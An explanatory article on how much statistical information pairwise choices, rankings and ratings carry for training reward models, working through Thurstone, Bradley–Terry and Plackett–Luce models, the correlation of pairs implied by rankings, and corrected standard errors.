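# How much information rankings, ratings and pairwise choices carry for reward models

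## From judgements of answers to a reward model's score

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer from a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can read two answers and say which is better. The reward model learns from many thousands of these judgements and can then score answers that no person has read. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to a user's question, then collect judgements of its answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

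Lambert puts the cost of a serious effort to collect judgements at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, so it matters how much information the developer gets from each judgement. That depends partly on whether the judge chooses between two answers, puts several in order, or gives each one a mark. Psychologists and examiners faced the same choice of format long before language models existed, first with handwriting samples and later with examination scripts, and the statistical models behind today's reward models come largely from their work.

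### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a user asks why the sea is salty and a language model writes four answers. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but long-winded, C reads well but contains an error, and D digresses into the history of salt mining. The judge may be a paid labeller or another language model, and can respond in several ways.

In a pairwise choice the judge sees two of the answers, say A and C, and picks the better one. Four answers form six pairs, so covering them all takes six judgements. On some labelling screens the judge also marks how much better the winner is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic that has no option for a tie. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner.

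In a ranking, the judge puts all four answers in order: A, B, C, D. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this format to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K answers implies a winner for each of its K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36.

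A best-of-K choice is only the first step of a ranking. If the judge picks A from answers A, B, C and D, we know they prefer A to each of the other three, but not how they would order those three. Image generators such as Midjourney collect this kind of data whenever a user keeps one picture out of several.

A judge can rate an answer without comparing it with another. On a scale from 1 to 7, which Ouyang and colleagues used for overall quality, the judge might give A a 6, B a 5, C a 3 and D a 1. Ratings can record ties and how far apart answers are, but they also depend on how each judge uses the scale. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary data. Developers who have only ratings can turn them into pairs. UltraFeedback, a paper that presents a large collection of machine-made judgements, matched the highest-rated answer to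 each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

So most judgements reach the reward model as pairs, whether the judge ranked the answers, rated them or chose between two. Turning "A beat C" into a score for A requires a theory of how an answer's quality affects whether it wins.

### Thurstone's model

The oldest such theory dates from 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to measure qualities that cannot be measured physically. He had observed that the same judge, given the same two handwriting samples on different days, will not always choose the same one. He inferred that a sample's perceived quality fluctuates around a typical value, and he defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The typical value is the item's position on the scale. The curve's standard deviation, which he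 called the discriminal dispersion, is large for an item that strikes people very differently at different times.

When a judge compares A with B, each produces a perceived quality at that moment, and the item with the higher one wins. The difference between two normal quantities is itself normal, so the proportion of wins reveals how far apart the two typical values are. This is the law of comparative judgement:

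S_A − S_B = x_AB × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here S_A and S_B are the scale positions, σ_A and σ_B the dispersions, and r the correlation between the two fluctuations. x_AB is the point on the standard normal curve for the proportion of judgements in favour of A. It is zero if A wins half the time and 0.67 if A wins three quarters of the time.

In this full form the law has more unknowns than data, so Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case 1 concerns one judge who compares the same pairs repeatedly, with the correlation r the same for every pair. Case 2 replaces the repeated judgements of one person with single judgements from many people. Case 3 sets r to zero. Thurstone's defence of that step was that two opposite effects are at work: a judge in a generous mood sees both items as better than usual, while contrast makes a fine specimen lower the apparent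 quality of its neighbour. Case 4 assumes that the dispersions are similar, and Case 5 that they are all equal. The square root then shrinks to a constant:

S_A − S_B = 1.41σ × x_AB

If A wins 75 times in 100, the gap between A and B is therefore 0.95 dispersions. Thurstone considered Case 5 fit only for "rather coarse scaling". Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a review of the method's use in British examinations, notes that Thurstone expected dispersions to vary for complicated objects such as English compositions. Language-model answers are surely complicated in the same way. A long answer with a single disputed claim would probably divide judges more than a short one that is plainly right. Examiners have nevertheless usually adopted Case 5, and the standard reward model also assumes equal dispersions.

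Bramley also explains why comparison appealed to examiners. A severe judge sees every script as somewhat worse than other judges do. When that judge compares two scripts, the severity lowers both by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model's loss

The Bradley–Terry model keeps the structure of Case 5 and replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which is easier to compute. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, although *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of the pair. Suppose the four answers about the sea have strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 4/(4+3), or 57%, and beats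 D with probability 4/(4+1), or 80%.

Reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, which is the score r. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

and the log odds that A beats B equal r_A − r_B. For the four answers the scores are 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. Log odds add up along a chain, so the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C gives the gap from A to C, and two answers that no judge ever compared directly still have a definite distance between them.

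Switching from the normal to the logistic curve makes little difference for pairs. Bramley notes that the two curves nearly coincide once one is stretched by a factor of about 1.7. If A wins 75% of the time at a given gap, then at twice that gap A wins 91% of the time under the normal curve and 90% under the logistic curve.

To build the reward model itself, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the whole network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to minimise, known as the loss, is

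loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

With the scores above, the model gives A a two-thirds chance of beating C. If the judge chose A, the loss is 0.41. If the judge chose C, the loss is 1.10, and training will move the two scores towards each other. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A result that the model gave a 99% probability therefore barely changes the scores.

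The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Judges compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices do not directly establish whether a score of 2 means the same thing on different prompts.

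The other feature, which separates reward models from essay marking, is that a reward model computes each score from the answer's text. An examiner estimates a separate quality for each script and needs several comparisons of that script to do it. A script that wins every comparison gets no finite estimate, because the data set no upper limit on its quality. A reward model has no separate quantity for each answer, so a comparison of two answers about the sea also shifts the scores of answers about rivers. The model can therefore learn from answers that judges saw only once, but the formulas for the precision of a script's estimated quality apply to it more by analogy than directly.

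### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each step, an item's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the items that remain. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, write the probability of the whole ranking as the product of the picked items' chances.

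The ranking A, B, C, D has a probability of 0.133, which is the product of three probabilities. A comes first with probability 4/(4+3+2+1) = 0.40, B comes next among the remaining three with probability 3/(3+2+1) = 0.50, and C then beats D with probability 2/(2+1) = 0.67. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, has a probability of just under 0.01. If the answers were equally good, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of about 0.042. Even the most likely order occurs only about once in seven or eight rankings, so a single ranking is a rather noisy measure of the true order.

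With two items, only the first factor in the product can differ from 1, so the model is Bradley–Terry. The probability of a best-of-K choice is the first factor alone, which is 0.40 in the example.

The model also has a property that Han and Xu, following Hunter, call internal consistency. The chance that A ranks above B is the same whichever other items the judge ranked with them. One can check this by adding C to the pair. Three orders place A above B:

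- A, B, C has probability 4/9 × 3/5 = 0.267.
- A, C, B has probability 4/9 × 2/5 = 0.178.
- C, A, B has probability 2/9 × 4/7 = 0.127.

They sum to 0.571, or 4/7, the same as the chance that A beats B when the judge sees only those two. Adding D, or a hundred further answers, would not change it. This formally justifies reading pairs off a ranking, because if the model is right, each implied pair, taken by itself, follows the same Bradley–Terry probability as a separate comparison of the same two answers. Internal consistency does not establish how the implied pairs relate to one another.

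Thurstone's model shares this property, provided that each item's perceived quality does not depend on the other items on offer. The Plackett–Luce model also follows the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing A over B as the best item stay the same whatever else is on offer. In Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, those odds change with the other items. Suppose A beats each of its rivals 75% of the time and the rivals are equally good. With two rivals, A has a 60% chance of coming first under Plackett–Luce and 62% under Thurstone's Case 5. With eight rivals, as in a ranking of nine, the figures are 27% and 35%. Models that are almost indistinguishable on pairs can therefore disagree noticeably about long rankings.

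Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that Thurstone's approach and Luce's axiom become the same theory if the fluctuations in perceived quality follow a double exponential curve, a lopsided shape with a longer tail on the high side. Certain other curves also make the two equivalent when people choose only between pairs. Yellott proved that once the experiment includes choices among three items, only the double exponential does.

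Because the curve is lopsided, the probability of a ranking can depend on whether the judge builds it from the top or the bottom. If the judge picks the worst answer first and every pairwise probability stays the same, the order A, B, C, D has a probability of 12.7% instead of 13.3%. The direction makes no difference under Case 5, because the normal curve is symmetrical. The discrepancy here is small and unlikely to matter to developers, but it shows that the formula describes one particular way of making a ranking.

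Near-duplicates are a more practical worry. If A and B are equally good, each has an even chance of being the favourite. Under Plackett–Luce, adding a near copy of B cuts A's chance to a third, though a judge who prefers A to B will presumably prefer it to the copy too. Several answers from one language model to one prompt can easily be this similar. Case 5 with independent fluctuations has the same problem, so switching to the normal curve doesn't solve it. Luce's axiom does look sensible in Yellott's example, where every option is duplicated. A person choosing among coffee, tea and milk should be no more likely to take coffee if the table holds several identical cups of each.

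### How much information one comparison holds

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown number, such as the gap between A and B. The information is high if a small change in the assumed gap would make the observed results much less probable. Its inverse is the smallest error variance that an estimate can achieve in large samples. Information from independent comparisons adds up, so doubling the number of comparisons of the same pair halves this variance.

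For a single Bradley–Terry comparison the formula is short. Let p be the probability that A wins. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the score gap is 1−p if A wins and −p if A loses. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

This is greatest, at 0.25, when the two answers are equally good. It falls as the gap between them widens, because a result that was almost certain in advance provides little information about the size of the gap.

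| Chance of each result | Information, p(1−p) | Relative to an even match | Comparisons needed to equal 100 even ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.25 | 100% | 100 |
| 75:25 | 0.1875 | 75% | 133 |
| 90:10 | 0.09 | 36% | 278 |
| 99:1 | 0.0099 | 4% | 2,525 |

A hundred comparisons of an evenly matched pair provide 25 units of information and estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2 on the log-odds scale, compared with about 1 for a 99:1 pair. The same p(1−p) term appears in Han and Xu's results for large collections of items. When all the data are pairs, the precision of an item's estimated quality is the sum of p(1−p) over the comparisons that include it.

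Thurstone had already warned in 1927 that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 "are not equally reliable", and proposed weights to correct for it. His weights are based on the normal curve and fall more gently than p(1−p), so a 99:1 pair keeps about 11% of the weight of an even one instead of 4%. Exactly how much less a lopsided pair counts therefore depends on the model, and the p(1−p) rule should not be relied on too heavily at the extremes. Lopsided comparisons are still useful. A handful of judgements will show that A is better than D, but not whether A should win 95% of the time or 99.5%.

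This arithmetic assumes that the judge made each comparison separately, but people have long been tempted to apply it to comparisons inferred from a ranking. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), Thurstone considered a person who had ranked four items B, D, A, C, and listed the six pairwise results this implied "as though he had made them separately". Using rankings was attractive because comparing twenty items in every possible pair takes 190 judgements, while ranking them takes one sorting session. It also seemed to work. When 370 people ranked twenty handwriting samples for the psychologist Kate Hevner, the resulting scale was practically identical to the one from pairwise choices.

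But that agreement, which internal consistency would lead us to expect, concerns where the items sit on the scale, not how firmly a single ranking fixes those positions. Ouyang and colleagues found that the pairs from each labelling task were strongly correlated, so a ranking of nine items, which yields 36 pairs, may carry less evidence than 36 separate comparisons.

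## Why pairs taken from one ranking are not independent

A judge who ranks answer A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. The third result follows from the other two, so it adds no information. If the same judge had compared the three pairs separately, the third comparison could have gone either way, so its result would have added information. A list of the pairs implied by a ranking does not show whether the judge ranked the answers or compared each pair separately. This matters little with three answers but much more with nine or ten.

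### A ranking cannot contain a cycle

Separate comparisons sometimes form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Three comparisons have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of results. Two of these are cycles, and a ranking can produce only the other six. Maydeu-Olivares and Brown point out in *Item response modeling of paired comparison and ranking data* that N items have 2^(N(N−1)/2) possible patterns of pairwise results, of which only N! correspond to a ranking. That is 75% of the patterns for three items, 37.5% for four, about one in 190,000 for nine, and about one in ten million for ten.

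Cycles are fairly common when judges compare each pair separately. If answers A, B and C about the salty sea have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, three separate comparisons form a cycle 23% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, against 25% for answers of equal quality. Most such cycles are noise, but some may not be. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistical literature, Cattelan (2012) notes that people can be systematically inconsistent when items differ in several respects and a different respect decides each comparison. A labeller might prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its style. If asked for a ranking, the same labeller would have to settle on one order, and the data would not show the conflict.

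Treating the pairs implied by a ranking as independent in effect allows for cycles, which a ranking cannot produce. Some personality questionnaires ask people to rank statements in small blocks. For these rankings, *Estimating and Using Block Information in the Thurstonian IRT Model* gives the formula that follows from assuming independence, an "independence likelihood" that multiplies the probabilities of the implied pairs. If three statements are equally attractive, this formula gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/6, and the remaining 1/4 goes to the two cycles.

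However, the number of excluded patterns is a poor measure of how much information is lost. A ranking of ten answers is not ten million times less informative than 45 separate comparisons, because many of the excluded patterns would hardly ever occur anyway, especially if the answers differ a lot in quality. With strengths of 100, 10 and 1, separate comparisons form a cycle only 1.6% of the time. How much information the implied pairs add depends on how strongly they are correlated.

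### The correlation between implied pairs

Suppose a judge ranks three equally good answers, A, B and C, so that all six orders are equally likely. A beats B in three of the six orders, and A beats C in three. If these two results were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time. But A beats both whenever it comes first, which is a third of the time.

If a judge ranks answers A, B and C and every order is equally likely, A beats both B and C with probability 1/3. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the covariance of A's results against B and C is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each result has a variance of 1/4, so their correlation is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. They are correlated because A beating B is some evidence that A did well in the ranking generally, and so that it beat C too. The correlation stays at 1/3 when the judge ranks more answers, because every relative order of A, B and C is still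 equally likely. Pairs with no answer in common, such as A–B and C–D, are uncorrelated.

In a ranking of K answers, A takes part in K−1 implied pairs. The variance of its number of wins is the sum of K−1 variances of 1/4 and (K−1)(K−2) covariances of 1/12:

(K−1)/4 + (K−1)(K−2)/12 = (K−1)(K+1)/12

For K−1 independent comparisons, the variance would be (K−1)/4. The variance from a ranking is (K+1)/3 times as large. An analyst who treats all the implied pairs as independent comparisons therefore understates the error variance of the estimated qualities by a factor of 1.33 for rankings of three items, 1.67 for rankings of four, and 3.33 for rankings of nine. With nine items, the standard errors should be 1.8 times as large as those the analyst calculates.

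Collecting more rankings does not fix this, because the real and reported error variances shrink in the same proportion. The derivation assumes only that every order is equally likely, so it applies to the Plackett–Luce model, Thurstone's Case 5 and any other model that treats the items alike.

### How many separate comparisons a ranking is worth

The fairest way to compare formats is to count how many separately made pairwise choices would carry the same Fisher information as the judgement in question. I'll call this number the judgement's equivalent independent comparisons.

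 Under the Plackett–Luce model it is easy to work out, because a ranking is a series of picks.

Consider a single pick of the best from m equally good answers. Each answer is chosen with probability p = 1/m, and the information about its score is p(1−p), just as it is for a pair. Added up over the m answers, this comes to 1 − 1/m. For a pair the total is 1/2, so a pick from m answers is worth 2(1 − 1/m) pairwise choices. A judge who ranks K answers picks from K of them, then from K−1, and so on down to two. The whole ranking is therefore worth

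2(K − H_K), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

With three answers, the first pick carries as much information as 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 comparisons. The second pick is an ordinary choice between two answers, so it counts as 1. The total is 2.33 comparisons, although the ranking implies three pairs. All of the overcounting comes from the first pick, which supplies two of those pairs but is worth only 1.33 comparisons.

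A best-of-K choice consists of the first pick alone, so it is worth 2(K−1)/K comparisons, which is always less than two. A user who keeps one picture out of four provides the equivalent of 1.5 comparisons, and one who keeps the best of a hundred provides 1.98.

| Answers ranked (K) | Implied pairs | Ranking's worth, Plackett–Luce | Ranking's worth, Thurstone's Case 5 | Best-of-K choice's worth, Plackett–Luce | Most bits a ranking can hold |
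|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 1.8 | 21.8 |

The number of pairs implied by a ranking of K answers grows roughly with the square of K, but the information grows only slightly faster than K. Adding a tenth answer to a ranking of nine creates nine more pairs, which together carry as much information as 1.8 comparisons.

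The figures for Case 5 come from the same calculation with normal curves. They are about a tenth lower for long rankings, so the exact amount of information in a ranking depends on a modelling assumption that developers rarely check. Dividing the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine by the factor of 3.33 gives another figure, 10.8, which applies when an analyst gives every implied pair equal weight. Under Plackett–Luce, equal weighting is not quite the best use of the data.

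The last column gives a ceiling that requires no model of how judges choose. A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it holds at most one bit. A ranking of K answers has K! possible outcomes, so it holds at most log2(K!) bits. For three equally good answers, the result of A against B provides one bit. B against C then provides 0.92 bits, because if B lost to A, it probably lost to C as well. A against C provides only 0.67 bits, because the first two results have already settled it a third of the time. The total is 2.58 bits, or log2(6). These bits include any noise in the judge's response, so the ceiling doesn't measure how much a ranking reveals about quality.

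All of these figures except the ceiling assume that the answers are equally good. For the four answers about the sea, with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking is worth 3.4 even comparisons instead of 3.8. Six separate comparisons of those answers would also be worth less, 5.1 even ones instead of 6, so the ranking holds 67% of their information instead of 64%. For three answers with strengths of 100, 10 and 1, a ranking holds 95% of the information in three separate comparisons, compared with 78% for equal answers. Overcounting is therefore a minor problem when the answers are far apart, but such a ranking doesn't contain much information, in this case only two thirds as much as a single even comparison. Several answers from one language model to one prompt will often be close in quality, and for them the table should be a reasonable guide.

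### Shared errors in Thurstone's model

In Thurstone's model, pairs from one ranking are correlated because the same momentary error in A's perceived quality affects its comparisons with both B and C. If A happens to strike the judge as unusually good, it is more likely to win both.

Suppose the errors are independent, each with variance σ². Each difference between two errors then has variance 2σ², and the two differences that involve A have covariance σ², so their correlation is 1/2. Recording only which one won discards the size of the difference and lowers the correlation to (2/π) × arcsin(1/2), which is again 1/3.

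In Maydeu-Olivares and Brown's model, pairs that share an answer have correlated errors. The correlation is negative if the shared answer comes first in one pair and second in the other, as B does in B–C and A–B. In a ranking, the error for A–B plus the error for B–C equals the error for A–C, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers contain only eight separate quantities. When people judge pairs separately, the model adds a further error to each pair, which makes cycles possible. A ranking is the special case in which this extra error is zero.

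Maydeu-Olivares and Brown studied how to measure traits, such as how motivated someone is by work, from the way people rank or compare a set of statements. They warned that one cannot simply add up the information from dependent pairs, but found in simulations that treating the pairs as independent did very little harm to people's scores. With six or twelve items, scores that ignored the dependence correlated at about 0.998 with scores that allowed for it. This comparison covered only separately judged pairs, because the method that allows for dependence could not produce scores from rankings.

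The derivation above implies a problem with the standard errors, which the simulations did not compare. The values used in the simulations for six items give a rough idea of the size of the problem. For a ranking by a person with an average level of the trait being measured, such as motivation, adding up the information from the 15 implied pairs gives 11.9 units. Observing that person's exact feelings about all six items would give only 6.5 units, and a ranking cannot contain more information than the feelings that produced it. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Adding up the pairs gives a reliability of 0.92 for this person, when the true figure is at most 0.87.

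The same problem affects one of their examples with real data. In a study by Yang, Inceoglu and Silvester, 1,080 volunteers ranked nine features of a job, such as challenging work and job security. They reanalysed these rankings and estimated the reliability of the resulting motivation scores at about 0.75. That estimate is probably too high, because it treats the 36 pairs implied by each ranking as independent.

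### What happened when examiners analysed rankings as pairs

*Rank Ordering and Rasch Measurement* (Linacre, 1989) describes two ways to analyse rankings of examinees. One is to split each ranking into pairs. The other is to treat the ranking as if the judge had given each examinee a different grade on a scale with as many grades as examinees. An examinee's place in a ranking of ten then counts as one observation instead of nine comparisons.

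Bramley tried both on the same data in *A rank-ordering method for equating tests by expert judgement* (Bramley, 2005), a study of English reading tests taken by 14-year-olds in 2003 and 2004. Twelve judges each received four packs of ten scripts, five from each year, and ranked each pack from best to worst. The 48 rankings implied about 2,160 pairs. If the scripts in each pack had been equally good, the rankings would be worth 600 to 680 separate comparisons, according to the table above.

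When Bramley plotted the quality estimates from the two analyses against each other, the points lay on a straight line. Splitting the rankings into pairs had not changed the scripts' relative positions, but it had made the scale look more precise than it was. Bramley's 2007 review describes the reliability from the pairs analysis as "artificially inflated". *Locating objects on a latent trait using Rasch analysis of experts' judgments* (Bramley, 2010) reports that in later work by his group at Cambridge Assessment, an examinations organisation, the two methods tended to give very similar results apart from the inflated reliability. The group had usually used pairs anyway.

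That is a sensible choice for placing the scripts on the scale, but it is riskier if one also wants to know whether there are enough data. Suppose an analysis that splits rankings of ten scripts into pairs gives a reliability of 0.95, which means that error accounts for 5% of the variance in the estimates. If the scripts in each ranking were about equally good, the true error variance would be 3.67 times as large, and the reliability would be 0.82. The correction would be smaller if the scripts differed more in quality.

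Bramley offered two reasons why the dependence might matter less in practice than in theory. The first, which he repeated in *Maintaining performance standards* (Bramley and Black, 2008), is that cycles would be very unlikely anyway if the scripts were far enough apart in quality. The calculation for strengths of 100, 10 and 1 supports this. But Bramley's group avoided putting very good and very poor scripts in the same pack, because the result would be obvious in advance, so many of the scripts ranked together were presumably fairly close in quality.

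He also argues that even separately judged pairs are not independent. Examination scripts take minutes to read, and judges remember them. In many of the studies he reviewed, judges kept one script from the previous comparison and picked up only one new one. A judge who has just decided that A is better than B, and B better than C, may well try to be consistent when comparing A and C, which would have much the same effect as ranking them. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat separate comparisons as a gold standard. It suggests that the reliability of ordinary comparative judgement may be somewhat inflated too, but it does not make the reliability from implied pairs any more trustworthy.

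Rankings can still save time after the correction. Bramley reports that judges took 30 to 45 minutes to rank ten scripts, which is at most a minute for each of the 45 implied pairs. If the ranking is counted as 12 to 14 independent comparisons instead, each took between two and four minutes. Separate comparisons in the examination boards' studies took about five minutes each, although those scripts were longer.

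### Shared ranking, shared judge and shared prompt

Bramley's point about memory shows that pairs can be dependent even if they do not come from the same ranking. For reward models, it helps to distinguish between dependence from a shared ranking, a shared judge and a shared prompt.

The effect of a shared ranking, calculated above, arises because the judge forms one impression of each answer and uses it in every pair that includes that answer.

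Comparisons made by the same judge are also dependent if the judge's tastes are stable. Cattelan's review uses a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six European universities in pairs and said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. She estimates that, if Milan and another university were otherwise evenly matched, speaking good Italian would raise a student's chance of choosing Milan from 44% to 80%. That preference affects all five of the student's comparisons that involve Milan, even if the student makes them on different days. A labeller who likes long answers or dislikes bullet points will affect the data for a reward model in the same way.

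How much more information separate comparisons give than a ranking depends on why judgements vary. If a labeller's impression of an answer changes from moment to moment, as in Thurstone's Case 1, 36 separate comparisons of nine answers are 36 independent pieces of evidence. If each labeller's impressions are fixed and differ only between people, the 36 comparisons will reproduce the labeller's ranking exactly and add nothing to it. In that situation, under Case 5, one labeller's ranking gives as much information as 10.9 comparisons by different people, and even the labeller's exact impressions of all nine answers, reported as numbers, would give only as much as 12.6. Getting more information then requires asking more people.

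The dependence between separately judged pairs is presumably somewhere between zero and that of pairs taken from a ranking. Maydeu-Olivares and Brown's model covers these intermediate cases by giving each person a fixed impression of each item and adding a separate error for each pair. In their simulations, the variance of this error was at most half that of the impressions. At that maximum, two separately judged pairs that share an item have a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a ranking. The variances were assumed rather than measured from real judges, but the result shows that asking about each pair separately need not remove much of the dependence.

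A shared prompt matters even if a different person judges each pair. For estimating the quality of nine specific answers, 36 comparisons by 36 people are effectively independent. But a reward model has to learn which features make an answer good, so that it can score answers to other prompts. If A wins all eight of its comparisons, it may be because A is accurate, well organised or the only answer with a friendly opening. Eight wins are stronger evidence than one that people like A, but they do little to show why. Cattelan describes a comparable problem in sport, where statisticians allow for correlation between matches involving the same competitor. Anything about a competitor that the measured characteristics don't explain carries over between matches.

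The InstructGPT rankings have all three kinds of dependence, because in each task one person ranked several answers to one prompt. Suppose a developer buys 100 such rankings from 20 labellers, each covering nine answers to a different prompt. Together, the rankings imply 3,600 pairs. Under the Plackett–Luce model, they carry about as much information as 1,230 separate comparisons if the answers to each prompt are similar in quality and labellers' tastes do not carry over from one task to the next. But however the rankings are analysed, they cover only 100 prompts and the tastes of 20 people.

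## Estimating quality from rankings: the whole ranking, all its pairs, or some of them

A developer who has bought 100 rankings can turn them into scores by fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the whole rankings. Another way, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, is to split each ranking into all its implied pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them. The developer can also keep only some of the pairs. Statisticians use the term "rank breaking" for splitting rankings into pairs. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true scores as the data grow, and efficient if it needs few rankings to reach a given precision.

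### Three fits to the same 15 rankings

Suppose 15 labellers each rank the same three answers, X, Y and Z.

| Order, best first | X, Y, Z | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z | Y, Z, X | Z, X, Y | Z, Y, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The full Plackett–Luce likelihood treats each ranking as two picks, one from all three answers and one from the two that remain. The probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of these 30 picks, and the estimated strengths are the ones that make it as large as possible. At that point, the number of picks the model expects for each answer equals the number it received. The labellers picked X 13 times, because it came last only twice, so its equation is

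15x/(x+y+z) + 4x/(x+z) + 2x/(x+y) = 13

X was available for all 15 first picks. The second pick was between X and Z in the four rankings that put Y first, and between X and Y in the two that put Z first. Y has a similar equation, and solving the two with z fixed at 1 gives x = 3.90 and y = 1.99.

The all-pairs estimator uses the 45 pairs implied by the 15 rankings. X beat Y in 10 rankings, X beat Z in 12, and Y beat Z in 10. Bradley–Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these proportions exactly, since 4/6 = 10/15, 4/5 = 12/15 and 2/3 = 10/15.

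An estimate from chosen pairs uses only the pairs in which the top answer in a ranking beats each of the others. X came first nine times, Y four times and Z twice, so X leads Y by 9 to 4 and Z by 9 to 2, and Y leads Z by 4 to 2. Strengths of 9, 4 and 2, or equivalently 4.5, 2 and 1, fit these counts perfectly.

| Method | Strengths of X, Y, Z | Usual standard error of the X–Z gap | Corrected standard error |
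|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ranking | 3.9, 2.0, 1 | 0.55 | none needed if the model is right |
| All implied pairs | 4, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| First place against the rest | 4.5, 2, 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The standard errors are on the log-odds scale, where strengths of 4 and 1 are 1.39 apart. The three sets of strengths differ by much less than these errors. But the usual standard error for all pairs is smaller than the one for the whole ranking, which cannot be right. If the Plackett–Luce model is true, no consistent method of this kind can be more precise than the full likelihood in large samples.

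### Why all the pairs lead to the right answer

The all-pairs estimator finds the true strengths even though it treats dependent results as independent. Han and Xu explain this by showing that it chooses strengths for which each answer's expected rank equals its observed average rank. In the example, X has an average rank of 1.53. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, Y beats X a third of the time and Z beats X a fifth of the time, so the expected rank of X is 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, which is also 1.53.

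An expected rank is a sum of pairwise probabilities, and the expectation of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are correlated. Under internal consistency, each of those probabilities follows the Bradley–Terry model. As rankings accumulate, the observed average ranks and the estimated strengths both approach their true values. Han and Xu also prove this convergence for collections in which the number of items grows with the number of rankings, provided that the rankings link the items well enough.

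When everyone ranks the same answers, the all-pairs estimator uses only their average ranks. Suppose one labeller gives the order X, Y, Z and another gives Z, Y, X. All three answers have an average rank of 2, so the all-pairs estimator scores them equally. The full likelihood makes Y 1.41 times as strong as the other two, because the Plackett–Luce model is based on a lopsided distribution under which a weak answer can come first by luck more easily than a strong one can come last. Coming last is therefore stronger evidence than coming first, and Y never came last. The full likelihood gains precision from details like this, but they are informative only if judges behave as the model assumes.

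### Correcting the standard errors

The usual formula calculates the error variance from the curvature of the log-likelihood, or how sharply the fit worsens as the strengths move away from the estimate. J is the matrix of these curvatures. X's entry in J is the sum of p(1−p) over its 30 comparisons, or 15 × (0.222 + 0.160) = 5.73. This would also be the variance of X's total number of wins if the comparisons were independent.

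To see how much the wins really vary, compare the rankings with each other. The model expects X to beat 1.47 answers per ranking. It beat two in nine rankings, one in four and none in two, so the squared deviations add up to

9 × 0.53² + 4 × 0.47² + 2 × 1.47² = 7.73

Do the same for the other answers, and for the products of one answer's deviations with another's, and the results form a second matrix, M. The corrected variance is

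J⁻¹ M J⁻¹

which statisticians call the sandwich variance, because M sits between two copies of J⁻¹. If the pairs were independent, M would be about equal to J and the formula would reduce to the usual J⁻¹. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, prove that the sandwich gives the right variance in large samples for any consistent way of breaking rankings. In the example it raises the standard error of the X–Z gap from 0.50 to 0.59.

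This calculation counts each ranking as one observation, so the data set has 15 observations, not 45. With so few, the correction is itself uncertain. If M comes from the fitted Plackett–Luce model instead of the observed deviations, the standard error is 0.57. If each labeller ranked answers to many prompts, adding up each labeller's deviations before squaring them would be safer, and would also allow for stable personal tastes. A data set from 20 labellers would then have only 20 observations, however many rankings they made.

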